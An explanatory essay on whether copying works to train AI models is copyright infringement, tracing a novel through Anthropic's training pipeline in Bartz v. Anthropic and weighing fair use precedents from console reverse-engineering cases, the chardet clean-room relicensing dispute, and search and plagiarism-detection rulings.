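# Whether Automation Changes the Legal and Moral Character of Copying for AI Training

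## What is copied when a model is trained, and what does copyright ask about it?

Copyright is the set of exclusive rights that the law gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, a photograph or a computer program. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model means adjusting its numerical parameters by running it repeatedly over a collection of examples. For models that generate text or pictures, those examples include very large numbers of copyrighted works. By December 2025, authors, artists and publishers were pursuing more than 50 lawsuits over this practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a staff paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee for a legislative hearing.

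US law gives the copyright owner the rights to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works such as a film adaptation. Reading a novel, remembering its plot or learning a technique for pacing from it involves none of these, so a person needs no licence to do so. A computer, however, cannot process a text without first holding it in some form, so training a model on a novel requires reproducing it. Copyright therefore applies when a developer uses a machine to do what a person may freely do with a book. The dispute is over whether that difference matters or is only an accident of how computers work.

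### One novel on its way into a model

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Bartz v. Anthropic, describes the process in detail. Andrea Bartz, a novelist, and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of the books in the case is Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*.

Anthropic acquired Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* at least four times. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company then took at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, both shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated books and papers). *The Lost Night* was in all three collections. In 2024 Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings,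 scanned the pages into files with machine-readable text and threw the paper away. The scanned books also included Bartz's novel.

All of these files went into what staff called a research library, which Anthropic planned to keep "forever". Engineers chose subsets of the library for training and made a working copy of each book they chose. Software removed headers, footers and page numbers to produce a cleaned copy. It then broke the text into short sequences of characters, called tokens, and replaced each with a number from a dictionary Anthropic had made. The training software copied this tokenised version repeatedly, and Anthropic conceded that it could not practically estimate the total number of copies. The court found that at least one work by each author went through every phase, but it did not trace every title into every model, so *The Lost Night* stands here for whichever of Bartz's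 novels went through them all.

The numbers are necessary because a model is a mathematical function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* gives a small example, in which a firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising. The firm starts with a guess, say sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, and compares the predictions with past figures. It then changes the two parameters to reduce the average squared error, and might arrive at sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500. A language model has billions of parameters, called its weights, and it predicts the next token from the ones before it. For a passage of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the training software computes the probability that the model gives to t₂ after t₁, to t₃ after t₁ and t₂, and so on. It then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the sum of log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

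At every step, the software scores the model against the exact token in the training text, here the words Bartz wrote. A summary of the novel or a list of its ideas would therefore not serve the same purpose. The resulting weights may contain nothing recognisable from the book, or a good deal of it. The Bartz court assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' works, but did not decide whether they had.

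The last stage is output. Anthropic placed filters between the trained model and Claude's users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy of their books.

### Which of these is a copy in law?

To establish infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Under the US Copyright Act, something counts as a copy if the work is "fixed" in it, meaning stable enough to be perceived or reproduced, including by machine, "for a period of more than transitory duration". The US Copyright Office applied this definition to the training pipeline and reached different conclusions for different stages.

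| Stage | Is there a copy in the legal sense? |
|---|---|
| Download or scan | Yes. Each new file reproduces the whole novel, and it makes no difference that the source was open to the public. |
| Storage | Yes, for every duplicate that a developer moves between drives. Deleting the file later does not undo the copying. |
| Cleaning | Yes. Editing the text may also infringe the right to prepare derivative works. |
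| Splitting into tokens | Yes, on the Office's reasoning. A change of format is still reproduction, and a reader need not be able to perceive the text directly. |
| Loading into memory | Perhaps. It depends on how long the text stays there. |
| Weight updates | Only if the weights retain substantial protected expression from the novel. |
| Output | Only if the model produces text that replicates or closely resembles the novel. |

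Courts argued about copies in memory long before anyone trained a language model. A computer's working memory, or RAM, loses its contents when the power goes off, so it is doubtful whether anything in it is fixed, as a copy must be. In MAI Systems v. Peak Computer (1993), a maintenance firm switched on a computer, which loaded MAI's software into RAM, and a technician read the error log to diagnose a fault. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the loaded software was a copy because it had stayed in memory long enough for the technician to read the log.

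The passage, which Digital Law Online's *RAM Copies* reproduces from Lee Hollaar's 2002 treatise, is more tentative than the rule people now draw from it. The judges had found no earlier case that specifically held the same, called their own authorities "somewhat troubling", and noted that Peak had cited no facts to the contrary. Hollaar also pointed out that if every loading makes a copy, a person who runs a $100 program eleven times has made $1,100 worth of copies, which exceeds the $1,000 threshold for criminal infringement that Congress set in 1997. Senator Orrin Hatch told the Senate that the bill was not meant to count incidental copies more than once. Training raises the same problem on a larger scale, because on a literal reading of MAI, each loading of a novel makes another copy.

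The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a narrower view in 2008 in Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings. The cable company Cablevision's remote recording service passed television programmes through a buffer that held each piece of data for no more than 1.2 seconds. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2008), the court read the definition as requiring both that a medium embody the work and that the work remain there for more than a transitory period. The buffer did not meet the second requirement. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Copyright Alert*, the court read MAI as holding that loading a program into RAM can make a copy, and declined to hold that it always does.

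Which precedent fits training depends on how the training is engineered. A 90,000-word novel comes to about 117,000 tokens, at the 1.3 tokens per word in the leaked GPT-4 figures that the California committees cite. OpenAI's first GPT model took in 512 tokens at a time, so software would have fed it the novel in about 230 pieces, which looks rather like Cablevision's buffer. Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of up to 128,000 tokens, long enough to hold the whole novel at once. These token limits don't show how long the text stays in memory, and the Copyright Office concluded only that such copies may last long enough to infringe.

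Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue more confidently in *Position* that training satisfies the duration requirement because it uses the same works repeatedly over long periods. That does not follow from the Second Circuit's test, which measured how long each piece of data stayed in the buffer, not how often more data arrived. In most cases the answer matters little, because the developer has already made durable copies at earlier stages.

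### Ideas, expression and the fair use defence

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), described that limit as part of a trade-off between the benefits of giving authors an incentive to create and the drawbacks of restricting copying. Anyone may use the premise of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, its themes or its way of building suspense, but its sentences belong to her.

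AI companies rely on the distinction between ideas and expression. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are only "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. On that view, a trained model contains only what any reader may take from a novel. In Bartz, however, the court found that Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' for their creative expression and wanted "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Both accounts can be true, since a pattern in someone's prose may be free for all to use even if the prose is not. But the distinction bears on what the weights contain and does not excuse the complete copies that a developer makes to train the model. The developer needs a defence for those copies.

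In the United States the main one is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying after a court has weighed four statutory factors. The defendant carries the burden of proof, and judges consider the factors together instead of counting them up. For the novel they come out roughly as follows:

- **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. Anthropic trained Claude to sell a service that brings in more than a billion dollars a year.
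- **The nature of the work.** A novel is creative, and courts may protect artistic work more strongly than functional work such as software.
- **The amount taken.** Anthropic copied the whole book, many times.
- **The effect on the market** for the work or on its value. This depends on which losses count, and on whether the copying caused them.

Most of the argument about AI concerns the first factor and transformative use, meaning a use whose purpose or character differs from the original's. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music (1994), after the rap group 2 Live Crew used lyrics and music from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" in their own song. The Court asked whether the new work merely supplanted the old one or added something new, "with a further purpose or different character". The song could qualify because it might be a parody; new lyrics and a new genre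 were not enough by themselves. A parodist has to imitate the original to comment on it, whereas a satirist who mocks society at large could do so without borrowing, and so needs to justify the borrowing. The Court added that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial character weighs against it.

*Campbell* also described a transformative work as one that alters the original with new "expression, meaning, or message". The Andy Warhol Foundation based its case on that phrase, arguing that Warhol had given a new meaning to Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* had paid Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use the photograph once as a reference. Warhol was the artist, and he made 15 further works from it. When Prince died in 2016, the Foundation licensed one of these to Condé Nast for $10,000 for the cover of a commemorative magazine, and Goldsmith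 received nothing.

The U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that this was not enough for the first factor to favour the Foundation. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him. The majority reasoned that if any new meaning made a use transformative, the owner's right to license adaptations would mean little, because nearly every adaptation adds new meaning. When the two uses share the same or a very similar purpose and the later one is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts, wrote that the decision would "make our world poorer". The majority ruled only on the licence to Condé Nast and gave no opinion on Warhol's making of the pictures.

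Much then depends on how a court describes the purpose of training. Developers usually argue that a novel entertains its readers while the training copy teaches a model about patterns in language, so the two purposes are very different. A court could also describe the purpose in terms of the product. The *Bartz* court found that customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as the authors did, and a novelist may feel that this purpose is uncomfortably close to her own. Utsunomiya and colleagues adopt the second description and conclude that *Warhol* rules out fair use for training. That conclusion goes too far, because the *Warhol* majority treated difference of purpose as a matter of degree, decided only one of the four fair use factors, and left room for other justifications.

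*Warhol* also requires a court to examine each use separately, since the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Anthropic therefore needs separate defences for the copies of *The Lost Night* in its permanent library and the copies in its training runs. The *Bartz* court assessed the two uses separately, excusing the training copies but not the pirated library.

### Automation, scale or output

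The reproduction right covers a person who types out one novel by hand as well as a company that downloads seven million books. Utsunomiya and colleagues stress that infringement is complete at the moment of copying, and compare a developer who later filters a model's output to a thief who returns the goods. The comparison holds only if a fair use defence fails, because under the statute a fair use is not an infringement. So if training differs from reading in a way that ought to matter, the law has to account for the difference through fair use or new legislation. There are three candidates for that difference.

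One test for responsibility is automation, meaning whether a machine did the work that a reader would otherwise do. Under this test, a developer would be responsible for running a single copy of *The Lost Night* through a training program, even if the model never produced any text, while a student who learned from the same copy would not be responsible. The test could also favor the developer, because someone might argue that copying by machine is more innocent when nobody reads or enjoys the training copy as a novel. In either version, the size of the collection is irrelevant.

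If scale determines whether training requires permission, a researcher could train a small model on Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* without permission, but Anthropic could not use the same book among seven million others. A court would also have to decide whether to measure scale by the number of works, the number of copies of each work or the volume of text the finished model generates, because these can vary independently.

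Under an output test, the copies inside the company would not matter in themselves. On the facts of the Bartz case, Anthropic would owe the novelist nothing for training, since no user received any of her text. If Claude had reproduced a chapter for a user, Anthropic would be responsible even if it had trained on one lawfully bought copy. A new thriller that a user writes with Claude's help, which repeats none of Bartz's sentences but sells to the same readers, is a harder case. The court accepted that Claude could help people write such books, but an output test cannot be applied to them until someone decides whether such competition counts as a harm.

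## When is copying excused because it is only a step towards something else?

Under US copyright law, copying a work can infringe even when the copy is only a step in making something that does not contain the work. This is called intermediate copying, and courts excuse some of it as fair use. The best-known decisions excusing it come from disputes over video game consoles in the 1990s, and AI developers now rely on them to defend training.

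### The default rule

Helen Walker published a set of 72 cards for teaching the I Ching, an ancient Chinese method of fortune-telling. In 1971 she sent a sample deck to a publisher at its request, and the publisher soon advertised its own I Ching cards. Walker transferred her copyright to another company on 2 March 1972, so she could sue only for copying before that date. The rival cards did not go on sale until late May. Her only evidence of copying before the transfer was a set of blueprints, or proofs of the artwork, and even those may not have existed by 2 March.

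In *Walker v. University Books, Inc.* (1979), the Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's ruling that a blueprint is a mere plan and cannot be a copy. Judge Jesse Curtis wrote that the issue was whether the publisher had used Walker's cards to make the blueprints. He considered it irrelevant that the blueprints were only a step in manufacturing something else, or that nobody had sold them.

The holding in *Walker* is narrower than the rule lawyers cite it for, that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the final product does not. Walker alleged that the finished cards infringed too, and Curtis held only that a blueprint can be a copy, leaving open whether these blueprints had copied anything. The Ninth Circuit adopted the broader rule thirteen years later, in a case about video games.

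### Code that nobody can read

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, but customers usually receive object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. For software, this often involves disassembly, which turns object code back into something like source code. Accolade, an independent games company, disassembled Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's Genesis console. It had considered a licence from Sega, but Sega wanted to be the exclusive manufacturer of every game Accolade produced.

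Accolade's engineers bought a Sega Genesis console and three Sega cartridges and wired a decompiler into the console's circuits. They printed out the code of all three games and marked what the games had in common. Then they loaded the code back into a computer and changed parts of it to see what happened. They used what they learned to write a manual describing what a game needed to run on the Genesis, and Accolade used the manual to adapt games that it had mostly developed for other machines. A later version of the console would run a game only if it found the letters S-E-G-A at a particular place in the code, so Accolade copied a header of 20 to 25 bytes into each game. Its games were 500,000 to 1,500,000 bytes long, so Sega's code made up at most 0.005% of any of them.

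In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Accolade argued that intermediate copying does not infringe unless the end product is substantially similar to the original. Judge Stephen Reinhardt (1992), writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected that argument. Relying on *Walker*, he held that Accolade's printouts and computer files were copies and could infringe even if its games did not. Accolade therefore had to rely on fair use, and it won on that ground.

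The reason was that companies distribute software as object code, which people cannot read. Copyright does not protect the functional parts of a program, such as the procedure by which a game and a console communicate. But players could not see that procedure on the screen, and disassembling the code to find it means copying the code. If disassembly were always unfair, Sega would control the function as well as the expression, without meeting the stricter requirements for a patent. Reinhardt also rejected the trial judge's suggestion that Accolade could peel the layers off Sega's chips, because that yields only a diagram of the object code, which somebody would still have to translate.

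Sega gained little from the remaining considerations. Accolade had copied entire programs, but the court gave this very little weight because Accolade's ultimate use of them was so limited. Accolade was a commercial competitor, but its direct purpose in copying was to study compatibility, and its work had increased the number of independently designed games. On market harm, Reinhardt distinguished copying that usurps the market for the original from copying that merely lets a newcomer sell works of the same type. A customer might well buy both companies' football games. The court held that disassembly is fair use as a matter of law if it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for seeking them.

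### How Atari lost

In September 1992, a few weeks before the *Sega* opinion, the Federal Circuit also accepted reverse engineering as fair use but ruled against the company that did it. That court handles patent appeals, and it heard the case because patents were also involved.

Nintendo's console contained a chip running a program called 10NES, which worked as a lock, and authorised cartridges carried a chip with the key. Atari tried to work out the program by monitoring the signals between the two chips, and then by peeling a chip and examining the code under a microscope, but both attempts failed. In December 1987 it took a licence that limited it to five new Nintendo games a year. Early in 1988 its lawyer obtained the 10NES source code from the Copyright Office by stating that Atari was defending an infringement suit and needed the code for the litigation. No such suit existed until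 Nintendo brought one in November 1989. Atari's engineers used this copy to correct mistakes in their own transcription of the object code, and then wrote a program called Rabbit that unlocked the console.

In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992), Judge Randall Rader held that Atari was free to peel and disassemble chips it had rightfully acquired. But he also held that fair use requires an authorised copy of the work, so the defence did not cover anything Atari copied from the Copyright Office's version.

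Atari would probably have lost even if its copy of Nintendo's program had been lawful. Rabbit ran on a different microprocessor and used a different programming language, so its instructions did not match Nintendo's line by line. But both programs shut the chip down after an erroneous message, which was not necessary to unlock the console. Rabbit also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own program in 1987. Rader took these unnecessary features as strong evidence that Atari had copied Nintendo's expression as well as the program's function.

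### How many copies are too many?

Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software that let people play Sony PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To write it, engineers bought a PlayStation and extracted its BIOS, the program that operates the console. They ran the BIOS on their own computers and observed the signals between it and their simulated hardware. When observation was not enough, they disassembled parts of the code. Each time they started a computer, it copied the BIOS into memory. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

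Sony argued that most of these copies were unnecessary, because the engineers could have disassembled the whole BIOS first, then written and used their own. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.*, Judge William Canby (2000) accepted this but held that it did not matter, because the necessity requirement applied to the method, not to the number of times the engineers used it. If they had left their computers on, they might have made as few as one copy per machine, so a rule based on the number of copies would be easy to manipulate. It would also push engineers towards less efficient ways of working. A contemporary commentary, Mondaq's *Copyright Law*, concluded that fair use now covered extensive copying that was not technically necessary. That is right about the number of copies, but Sony did not dispute that Connectix had to copy the BIOS somehow.

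Canby was also more lenient than Rader about a copy of doubtful origin. One Connectix engineer had downloaded a BIOS from the internet, and the team began work with it before realising it was the Japanese version. Canby left open whether the download infringed. The download had played little or no part in the final product, so he saw no reason to block sales, and said damages would be enough if Sony had a claim. In *Atari*, by contrast, the improperly obtained code had helped the engineers finish their work.

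### Copying that stays in the product

The copied lines in Google v. Oracle (2021) stayed in the product, so the case is not strictly about intermediate copying. When Google built its Android system for phones, it copied about 11,500 lines from the Java programming platform, which Oracle later acquired. These lines were declaring code, the names and formats that programmers use to call ready-made tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The copied lines made up 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the Java interface.

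The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected the declaring code, and held by six votes to two that Google's use was fair. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most programs, and that Google took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills on a new platform. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the majority had disregarded serious harm to Oracle. He pointed out that Amazon had used Android's free availability to negotiate a 97.5% discount on its Java licence.

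The decision took a less strict view of when copying is necessary. Google could have written new declarations, as it did for other parts of Android, but programmers would then have had to learn them. Accolade had no comparable alternative to copying.

### Does a collection of books meet the same conditions?

Together, the console cases excuse copying when a work has functional elements hidden in code, copying is necessary to reach them, and the copier has a legitimate purpose and obtained the work lawfully. A collection of novels and articles meets some of these conditions better than others.

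ROSS Intelligence used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a competing legal search tool. It argued in court that, as in the software cases, it had made only intermediate copies and its product gave users no infringing text. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, distinguished those cases and rejected the fair use defence. In September 2026 the Third Circuit also held that the copying was not fair.

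The developers' best argument on hidden elements is that nobody can see the statistical patterns of a language by reading. A person who reads *The Lost Night* cannot work out how often each token follows another across millions of books. Only software can do that, and it has to copy the books first. On this view, the patterns resemble the Genesis interface because anyone is free to use them but can only get at them by copying.

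Rightsholders can answer by quoting Reinhardt, who contrasted software with works whose unprotected aspects are "readily accessible to the human eye", such as accounting textbooks, and gave Sega's games less protection than "more traditional literary works". Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), a group of fifteen copyright scholars supporting Thomson Reuters, make a similar point in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*. They argue that *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Oracle* concern functional code and artificial restraints on competition. They add that if anyone could excuse copying by claiming to want only the facts in a work, "the exception would swallow copyright law whole".

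The developers are right that a reader cannot see patterns across a large collection. But Reinhardt was concerned about monopoly, and on that point the comparison between training and disassembly is weak. If Sega could forbid disassembly, nobody else could discover how to make a game run on the Genesis. Bartz gains no control over English grammar or the conventions of the thriller by refusing to let a company train on her novel, because anyone can learn them from other books.

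The same difference affects whether the copying is necessary. Developers can fairly say that they cannot train a model on a text without copying it, and Canby's reasoning suggests that the number of passes over the text should not count against them. But they usually don't need any particular book. Accolade had to study Sega's code because it needed Sega's interface, whereas a developer can teach a model English from licensed books or books whose copyright has expired. The developer may reasonably reply that old books lack current facts and vocabulary, and that a smaller collection produces a worse model, but this supports copying recent books in general, not any one of them. If a developer says it needs Bartz's novel in particular because the writing is good, it comes close to admitting that it wants her expression.

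Purpose is more favourable to developers, at least for general-purpose models. Reinhardt gave Accolade credit for enabling new creative work, and a model that helps people write can have a similar effect. Aistars and colleagues argue that a court must look past training to the product's ultimate use, which for ROSS was to compete directly with Westlaw. But they distinguish generative AI, which can write its own text and has many uses, so their argument against ROSS does not automatically defeat Anthropic. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, goes further in a 2026 brief against OpenAI, denying that training serves a transformative purpose at all and arguing that the reverse engineering cases and *Oracle* are distinguishable.

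Lawful access depends on where each copy came from. The second-hand books that Anthropic bought and scanned resemble Accolade's cartridges. Its downloads from shadow libraries look more like Atari's copy from the Copyright Office, and are worse in one respect, because Atari used its copy to correct a transcription, while a developer that trains on a pirated book uses the file as raw material.

Developers can also point out that Rader based his rule on the idea that fair use presupposes good faith, and that Breyer doubted in *Oracle* whether bad faith has any role in the analysis. The Copyright Alliance maintains that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Even if the developers are right about good faith, they still need an excuse for the download, which is a separate copy.

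On balance, the reverse engineering cases help developers defend copying whole works and making multiple copies, but they do not provide a complete defence for training on prose. Training may still be lawful, because *Sega* describes one situation in which copying is fair as a matter of law, and a court can also find copying fair by weighing the four factors in the ordinary way.

### Clean rooms and the chardet rewrite

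Software companies can use clean-room rewriting to reduce the risk that a new program will infringe an old one. One team studies the old program and describes what it does, and another team writes the new program from that description without seeing the original code. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, gives the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 version of the IBM BIOS.

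The separation matters because creating something similar without copying does not infringe copyright. Curtis explained in *Walker* that an owner with no direct evidence of copying can rely on the defendant's access to the work and a substantial similarity between the two works. If the second team never had access to the original, any similarity is more likely to come from the shared function. But a clean room does not excuse the first team's copies. When the trial judge suggested that Accolade should have used one, Reinhardt replied that somebody would still have had to disassemble Sega's code to write the description.

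In 2026 a dispute over a small piece of free software raised the question of whether an AI model can act as the second team. Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of a piece of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that lets people modify the code but requires them to release modified versions on the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, wanted a more permissive licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite he had produced with Anthropic's Claude, under the permissive MIT licence.

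Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He wrote that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original code and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard conceded that the people who wrote the new version had not been kept separate from those who knew the old code. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show directly that his did not.

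Blanchard's main evidence came from JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code. It found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, while similarities among other releases were mostly between 80% and 93%. He had also started with an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or its stricter relative, the GPL. But Willison noticed from the project's records that Claude had lapsed once, by consulting a file from the old version that listed character sets and their properties.

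A low similarity score does not rule out that the new chardet derived from the original. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Jonathan Corbet (2026) points out that a translation of chardet into another language, such as Lisp, would also score low, yet most people would say that it derived from the original. *Atari* supports this point, since Atari lost even though Rabbit did not match 10NES line by line. A more revealing test would look for choices in the new chardet that its function does not explain, like the deleted instructions that reappeared in Rabbit.

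Nobody seems to have identified any protected expression that survived from earlier versions. For that reason, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of both the GPL and the LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring the new version to carry the LGPL. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker calls this "probably the right legal analysis" on copyright. The new version keeps the old public interface so that existing programs can use it without changes, but *Oracle* gives Blanchard a good argument that he may reuse it.

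Some critics cared more about the name. According to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, Blanchard's mistake was releasing the rewrite as the next version of the same package. Heather Meeker agrees that this may have been a strategic mistake, but notes that naming is usually a trademark matter.

Claude's training data poses a harder problem. Willison thinks it very likely included chardet, though he says there is no way to confirm this, and Corbet is sure it did. Heather Meeker suggests that an AI can serve as a "neutral actor" between the developer who specifies a program and the one who reimplements it, but this works only if the model was not trained on the original. A model trained on chardet is more like a second team whose members once studied the code, and telling them to ignore it would not restore the separation.

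In *Recreating Adobe*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 what it could do with software. The reply included a warning that the model can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training, and so can't guarantee a "clean" result. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but someone who uses a model for a rewrite has no obvious way to prove that the result is clean except by examining the code.

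If the model trained on the original chardet, the process is not a clean room in the traditional sense. Blanchard then cannot rely on lack of access to rebut a claim of copying, and a court would have to compare the two programs for protected expression to decide whether the new one infringes. Even if he won on that comparison, it would not settle whether Anthropic was entitled to copy chardet for training.

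The separation may be easier to defend for commercial software whose source code is secret, because a model is less likely to have trained on that code. Guadamuz describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs that appeared in October 2026, for which the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude to recreate seven of Adobe's creative applications. Adobe keeps most of its source code private, and the project says it worked from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's programs behave. Guadamuz cautions that nobody yet knows whether that account will withstand scrutiny.

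Open-source authors cannot protect themselves in that way, because they publish their code. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, a project that lets people run the Linux operating system on Apple's computers, moved its code from the MIT licence to the stricter GPL. It did so after finding what Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) calls "license laundering" with AI. The GPL will help against a rewrite only if it still contains protected expression from the original, because someone who copies only what the code does has no need of a licence.

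## Does copying count if only a machine reads the copy?

A search engine copies web pages so that software can record which words appear on them and where. People see the search results, but usually nobody reads the copies. Accolade's engineers, by contrast, printed out Sega's code and studied it. Between 2003 and 2015, US appeals courts decided five leading cases on automated copying: two about picture search, one about a plagiarism detector and two about scanned library books. In all five, they accepted fair use for the copying that made the service work.

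Matthew Sag, in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, uses the term "non-expressive use" for copying a work to extract facts or patterns, with no person reading or enjoying the copy as a work. AI developers would like the idea to cover training, since nobody at Anthropic, for example, read the seven million pirated books it copied. But the idea fits a language model less easily than an index, because the model produces prose for people to read.

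### Search results made of pictures

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used his pictures to draw visitors to his website, where he sold advertising space, books and travel packages. In January 1999 Arriba Soft's crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, copied 35 of his photographs for an image search engine. It downloaded each one at full size, made a small, low-resolution thumbnail to show users in search results, and then deleted the full-size file. When Kelly objected, Arriba removed the thumbnails that came from his own sites. Others had come from third-party sites, and he sued.

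In the Ninth Circuit's *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), Judge T.G. Nelson held that Arriba's thumbnails of Kelly's photographs were fair use. The photographs offered viewers an aesthetic experience, whereas the thumbnails helped people find things on the internet. Arriba had to copy each picture whole, because users might not recognise part of one. The thumbnails lost clarity when enlarged, so anyone who wanted a good copy still had to visit Kelly's site. Nelson did not decide whether Arriba could display the full-size pictures inside its own pages, because neither side had asked the trial judge to rule on that.

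Perfect 10 had a stronger claim of lost sales. It sold photographs of nude models through a subscription website and had licensed another company to sell small versions for mobile phones. Other websites republished the pictures without permission, and Google's image search turned those copies into thumbnails. The trial judge ordered Google to stop, reasoning that phone users could now save the small pictures for free. The judge also counted it against Google that its advertising programme shared revenue with some websites that carried infringing pictures. The programme as a whole brought in $630 million, or 46% of Google's revenue.

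The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2007). Judge Sandra Ikuta noted that the trial judge had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, and that the advertising figure did not show how much of the revenue came from sites with infringing pictures. She suggested that a search engine may be more transformative than a parody, because a parody usually entertains, as the original does, while a search engine turns a picture into a pointer to information.

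Both decisions mainly concern thumbnails, which people look at, rather than copies that only a machine reads. The judges relied on the thumbnails' different function and on the lack of proof that they replaced the full-size images. If Perfect 10 had shown that thousands of people were saving Google's thumbnails to their phones, the market factor might well have favoured it. The full-size files that Arriba's crawler downloaded and deleted are a purer example of machine reading, but Nelson considered them together with the thumbnails.

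### An archive that the staff do not read

The company iParadigms runs Turnitin, a service that checks students' work for plagiarism. Turnitin uses algorithms to make a digital fingerprint of each paper, and compares it with material on the internet, journal databases and papers that other students have submitted. The teacher receives a report estimating what percentage of the paper is not original. A school can also choose to have Turnitin archive its students' papers for future comparisons. At the time of the lawsuit, about 7,000 institutions subscribed, and students submitted about 125,000 papers a day.

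Four high school students sued over the archive. Three of them said their schools would give a zero to anyone who did not submit work through Turnitin, so they had submitted papers with a note objecting to archiving. Turnitin archived the papers anyway. The students argued that storing a paper whole and unaltered adds nothing to it. They also pointed out that the company earned millions from a growing collection of student work, and that a plagiarist could defeat the system by paraphrasing.

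In *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (2009), Judge William Traxler of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected all three arguments. He reasoned that a use can be transformative in purpose without changing the work, that profit is only one consideration, and that a tool need not work perfectly. Sag notes that, on the market factor, the court accepted that Turnitin might reduce demand for the students' essays among buyers of ready-made homework. But Turnitin would do so by exposing the copying, not by offering a substitute, and copyright does not protect against that kind of loss.

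The ruling comes close to covering a case in which only a machine reads the copies. The company's employees did not read the archived papers, and according to the company, only the students' own instructors had received their papers. The students also alleged that Turnitin could send a complete paper to another client on request, but they had no evidence that this had happened to theirs. The court therefore ruled only on the archiving, not on copies that a stranger might read.

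### Twenty million books

Google began scanning library books in 2004 and had scanned more than twenty million by the time the Southern District of New York decided *The Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* (2013). It gave the libraries digital copies of the books they had supplied. Several research universities pooled their copies in the HathiTrust Digital Library, which by 2014 had 80 member institutions and over ten million works. *Success has many copies* (2014), a case note, reports that members of the public who searched for a word there normally saw only page numbers and the number of times the word appeared.

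The Authors Guild sued both projects. In the first appeal to be decided, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit called a searchable database of full texts "quintessentially transformative". The judges saw little or no resemblance between a book and the list of page numbers a search returned. In a blog post, *Google Books Round 86* (2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann summed up their reasoning by saying that authors write to be read, not to be searched. HathiTrust kept four copies of each book, two on backup tape, which the court accepted as a sensible precaution. The court also refused to count lost licence fees for search as harm, because searching a book does not replace it.

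HathiTrust also gave the full text of books to people who could not read print because of blindness or another disability. Those readers used the books as authors intended, so the court held that this use was not transformative. The court still found the use fair because publishers had not adequately served those readers.

Google's own service showed searchers a little more, including short snippets of text around the search term. A separate tool, ngrams, charted how often particular words appeared in books from different periods. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the authors argued that Google's dominance of internet search should rule out fair use. They also argued that Google was depriving them of a market for licensed search, and that hackers might steal the scans and release the books. The Second Circuit rejected these arguments and held that copying whole books was "literally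 necessary" for the search to work. Sag treats the scanning as non-expressive because nobody read the scans, but he thinks the snippets needed an ordinary fair use defence because people did read them.

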